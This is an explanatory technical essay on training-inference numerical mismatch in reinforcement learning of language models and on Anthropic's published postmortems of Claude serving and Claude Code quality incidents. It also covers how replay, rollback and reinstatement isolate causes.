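The third run used batch-invariant kernels and a matching trainer. Its KL was exactly zero, a good check that the mismatch was gone, and training did not collapse. The second run stayed steady with the mismatch still present, so mismatch alone doesn't cause collapse. It does harm when the update rule doesn't account for it. However, the article shows only one run per condition, and some training runs fail by chance.

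### FP16 and an exact engine

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the root cause of the mismatch is BF16's coarse rounding. They built a training set of 1,460 problems, each of which their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had solved in 20 to 80 per cent of 40 attempts. Because the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound training method should bring its accuracy close to 100 per cent.

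The test used two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat. In BF16, GRPO, a standard method, peaked at 73 per cent in one and 84 per cent in the other, then collapsed. Truncated importance weights for individual tokens delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82 and 88 per cent. Weighting whole answers and discarding those with extreme weights kept training stable but slow, and reached 95 per cent. With both engines in FP16, simple importance weighting reached 99 per cent.

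To check whether FP16 helped just by making the model better at mathematics, the researchers tested the model before training. On AIME'24 with an 8,000-token limit, it scored 22.6 per cent in BF16, 20.1 in FP16 and 22.3 in FP32. They also had the training engine score the sampler's answers, and the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

Switching both engines to FP16 also makes the trainer's gradients more precise, a possible confound. To separate the two effects, Qi and colleagues kept the trainer in BF16 and changed only the sampler's precision. Training lasted longer with more precise sampling and was fully stable with FP32 sampling, though sampling then took nearly three times as long. The trainer's coarse rounding was therefore not enough on its own to cause the collapse.

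However, that result is slightly surprising if the mismatch explanation is right. If two BF16 engines have independent rounding errors of similar size, making one exact reduces the typical difference between them by only about 30 per cent. Either a modest reduction was enough, or the errors weren't independent, or precise sampling helped in some other way.

A cleaner test removes the mismatch altogether. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, a sampling engine that gives exactly the same probabilities as the trainer because both use the same model code and batch-invariant kernels. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with REINFORCE, a simple method that uses each batch of answers for a single update:

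| Sampling engine | Training reward | Reward on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before it degraded at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, afterwards | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

A similar contrast appeared with GRPO on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and it held for three random seeds. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, it fell to about 0.4 when the update used the sampler's probabilities, and eventually to almost zero when the update used the trainer's.

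The average δ was small throughout, but a few tokens in a batch could have a δ near 1, meaning one engine gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* attributes the contrast between the vLLM and VeXact runs entirely to mismatch, arguing that nothing else differs. But VeXact is a different program from vLLM, with its own model code and scheduling. A control run could use VeXact's sampler but deliberately add numbers in a different order from the trainer. If training collapsed again, that would show the mismatch was responsible.

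In another of the paper's measurements, 17.3 per cent of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to the one intended during the first ten steps of a run with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact. The zero seems almost too low. Tokens share weights, so even in exact arithmetic, an update that raises one token's probability would normally lower some others that it was meant to raise.

### Mismatch or learning rate

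In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that mismatch is a fixed numerical fault. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the mismatch grew during training and rose sharply around step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. They then cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 0.000001 to 0.0000001. The engines and number format stayed the same, but the mismatch remained small and training continued well past the earlier collapse.

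If mismatch depended only on the kernels and number format, the learning rate wouldn't affect it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where the model amplifies rounding errors. They also report that changing precision, including switching to FP16, did not prevent collapse in earlier work or in their own ablation, which contradicts Qi and colleagues.

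Their remedy is to lower the learning rate during training. Answers suddenly became about three times as long around step 100, well before the collapse. They keep the rate constant for about 1.8 times as many steps as it took to reach that surge, then halve it repeatedly until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. They also prove that the error in the gradient is at most C·T², where T is the length of the answer and C depends on the mismatch per token. Tripling the length raises this upper limit ninefold, though the actual error may grow more slowly.

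These results don't show that mismatch is harmless. The collapse may need both a mismatch and a high learning rate, just as the flip in the three-digit example needed both a varying order and a coarse format. Small updates also help with many kinds of training instability, so their success is only weak evidence of which kind was present. And in Zhang and colleagues' theory, rounding errors still cause the damage once the weights have become sensitive to them.

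VeXact's results are more direct evidence on whether mismatch matters, because the learning rate stayed the same while the mismatch disappeared. But they come from different models and data. The two groups could settle much of the disagreement with four runs on one model:

| | High learning rate | Low learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engines | Collapse, as both sides report | Stable, according to Zhang and colleagues |
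| Identical engines | Stable if mismatch is necessary; collapse if the updates alone are enough | Probably stable |

The bottom left cell matters most. The VeXact and Thinking Machines experiments suggest it would be stable, but neither used Zhang and colleagues' set-up.

*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) may link the two accounts. It argues that mismatch is worst for improbable tokens, with a bound proportional to 1 − p for a token of probability p. The bound has this form because raising one token's logit by a small amount ε raises its log-probability by about (1 − p)·ε. For ε = 0.1, the change is 0.001 when p is 0.99 and 0.099 when p is 0.01. The paper also argues that these errors are biased in one direction, so they don't cancel, and proposes leaving the least likely tokens out of the training objective.

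If so, mismatch could grow with no change in the kernels, because the model had begun to write more improbable tokens. A researcher could test this with teacher forcing, by saving the weights every 50 steps and having both engines score the same texts with each saved copy. If δ grew on those texts, the weights would have become more sensitive to rounding. If it grew only on newly written answers, the change in the text would be a better explanation.

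The two sides also disagree about which corrections work. Qi and colleagues found that truncated weights on individual tokens failed, while discarding whole answers worked. Zhang and colleagues found that truncated token weights were the only correction that prevented collapse. In the VeXact experiments, combining the two kinds of correction came closest to the run with identical engines. A correction that works on one model may therefore fail on another, and its success is weak evidence about what caused the collapse.

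Training and inference engines that compute identical probabilities may also become more practical. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports zero difference between the probabilities from vLLM and FSDP, even when the two divide a model among different numbers of GPUs.

### Three faults in one service

On a public service, the requests, servers and software all change while engineers are looking for a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. Users of Claude models began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month.

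| Fault | Began | Models affected | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | New routing rules, from 4 September |
| Servers with TPUs gave high probabilities to absurd tokens, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September |
| A compiler bug made the search for the most probable tokens return wrong ones | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollbacks from 4 September |

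A bad answer from Sonnet 4 on 30 August could have come from any of the three faults. Fixing one would have left the others in place, so complaints would have continued and a correct fix could have looked like a failure. The faults also had different symptoms and affected different platforms, which made the reports seem contradictory.

The routing fault at first affected only 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. If the model normally gives a good answer 80 per cent of the time and misrouting lowers this to 60 per cent, the overall rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points. By the formula for a minimum detectable effect, an evaluation would need about 980,000 requests from before the fault and as many from after it to detect that drop reliably. On 29 August a routine change in load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the affected share peaked at 16 per cent two days later.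 At that level, about 2,450 requests from each period would have been enough.

Repeating a question didn't necessarily help users check the problem, because the routing was "sticky" and later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as earlier ones. One user could get a run of poor answers while another saw nothing wrong, and both could reasonably assume their experience was typical.

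The compiler fault had a longer history:

1. Claude computed token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Two parts of the program could then disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out entirely.
2. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed this at temperature zero and added a workaround.
3. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix the disagreement and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.
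4. The removal exposed a separate bug in *approximate top-k*, a fast search for the most probable tokens. It sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The workaround had hidden the second bug for months. The symptom appeared only when the bug was present without the workaround, so an engineer who tested only the new code might have blamed the rewrite.

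A bug that depends on batch size, like this one, could also make answers worse at certain times of day without anyone intending it, because busy servers run larger batches. A user who recorded the time of each bad answer would then find a real correlation, and could easily but wrongly conclude that Anthropic lowers quality when demand is high. Many users already suspect this, and Anthropic denies ever doing it.

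### Replay, rollback and reinstatement

A *rollback* returns a service to an earlier version of its software. It removes a suspected cause, as an ablation does, but on a live service it doesn't hold the prompts fixed. This week's users may ask easier questions than last week's, or engineers may fix something else on the same day. On 4 September, for example, Anthropic deployed the new routing rules and rolled back the sampling code for Haiku 3.5. A fall in total complaints after that date couldn't have shown which change was responsible.

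Replaying saved requests restores the comparison. A careful version would go like this:

1. Save a request that produced a bad answer, with its token IDs, conversation history, random seed, server type and batch size.
2. Replay it on a test server with the current software until the fault appears again.
3. Undo one suspected change and replay the same request.
4. Reinstate the change and check that the fault returns.

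The second step matters because a rollback can only show that a change caused a fault if the fault was there beforehand. Anthropic failed to reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code as a sensible precaution, so that rollback provides no evidence that the bug had affected the model. The fourth step, reinstatement, guards against coincidence, because if the fault had gone away for some other reason, putting the old change back wouldn't bring it back.

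Reinstating a known fault for real users would be hard to defend, so engineers study it with a *reproducer*, a small program that triggers the fault. Anthropic's reproducer for approximate top-k ran the same code on TPUs and CPUs, and only the TPU results were wrong. This test held the inputs fixed and changed how the hardware executed the code, which narrows the fault to the TPU version, though not to a single operation in it.

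The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Adding a tool changed the execution path, so the engineers were inspecting a slightly different version from the one that had failed. Privacy rules also restricted their access to users' conversations, which left them with few bad requests to replay.

The final repair changed more than a mechanism ablation would. Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact search and moved more operations to FP32. The search determines which tokens the software can sample, so changing it alters the decoding rule as well as the execution path. Anthropic notes that the new version may treat a few borderline tokens differently.

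### When the product changes the prompt

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three more overlapping changes, all in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The software that runs the models was unaffected.

| Change | In place |
|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April |
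| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April |

Two of the changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. Anthropic restored the higher effort on 7 April, but the deletion bug remained for another three days. Anyone who still had trouble on 8 April might have concluded that the effort setting had never been a problem.

The deletion bug altered the inputs much as the old ARC-AGI-3 harness did. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw the agent forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

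Replaying one of those users' messages in a new session wouldn't have reproduced the fault, because it depended on the hour's pause and everything after it. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault harder to reproduce. One was running on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the fault in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

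The instruction to write shorter messages had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reverted the instruction. This ablation of the prompt follows the same logic as restoring kernels one at a time. It can also miss interactions between changes, and this instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

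Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic statement that the problems "had specific technical causes" and that the postmortem documented them in full. Outsiders can't confirm that the list of causes is complete, because they have neither the saved sessions nor control of the servers. Anthropic could test this by replaying a random sample of the sessions that users complained about, with all three changes reversed, and counting how many still went wrong.
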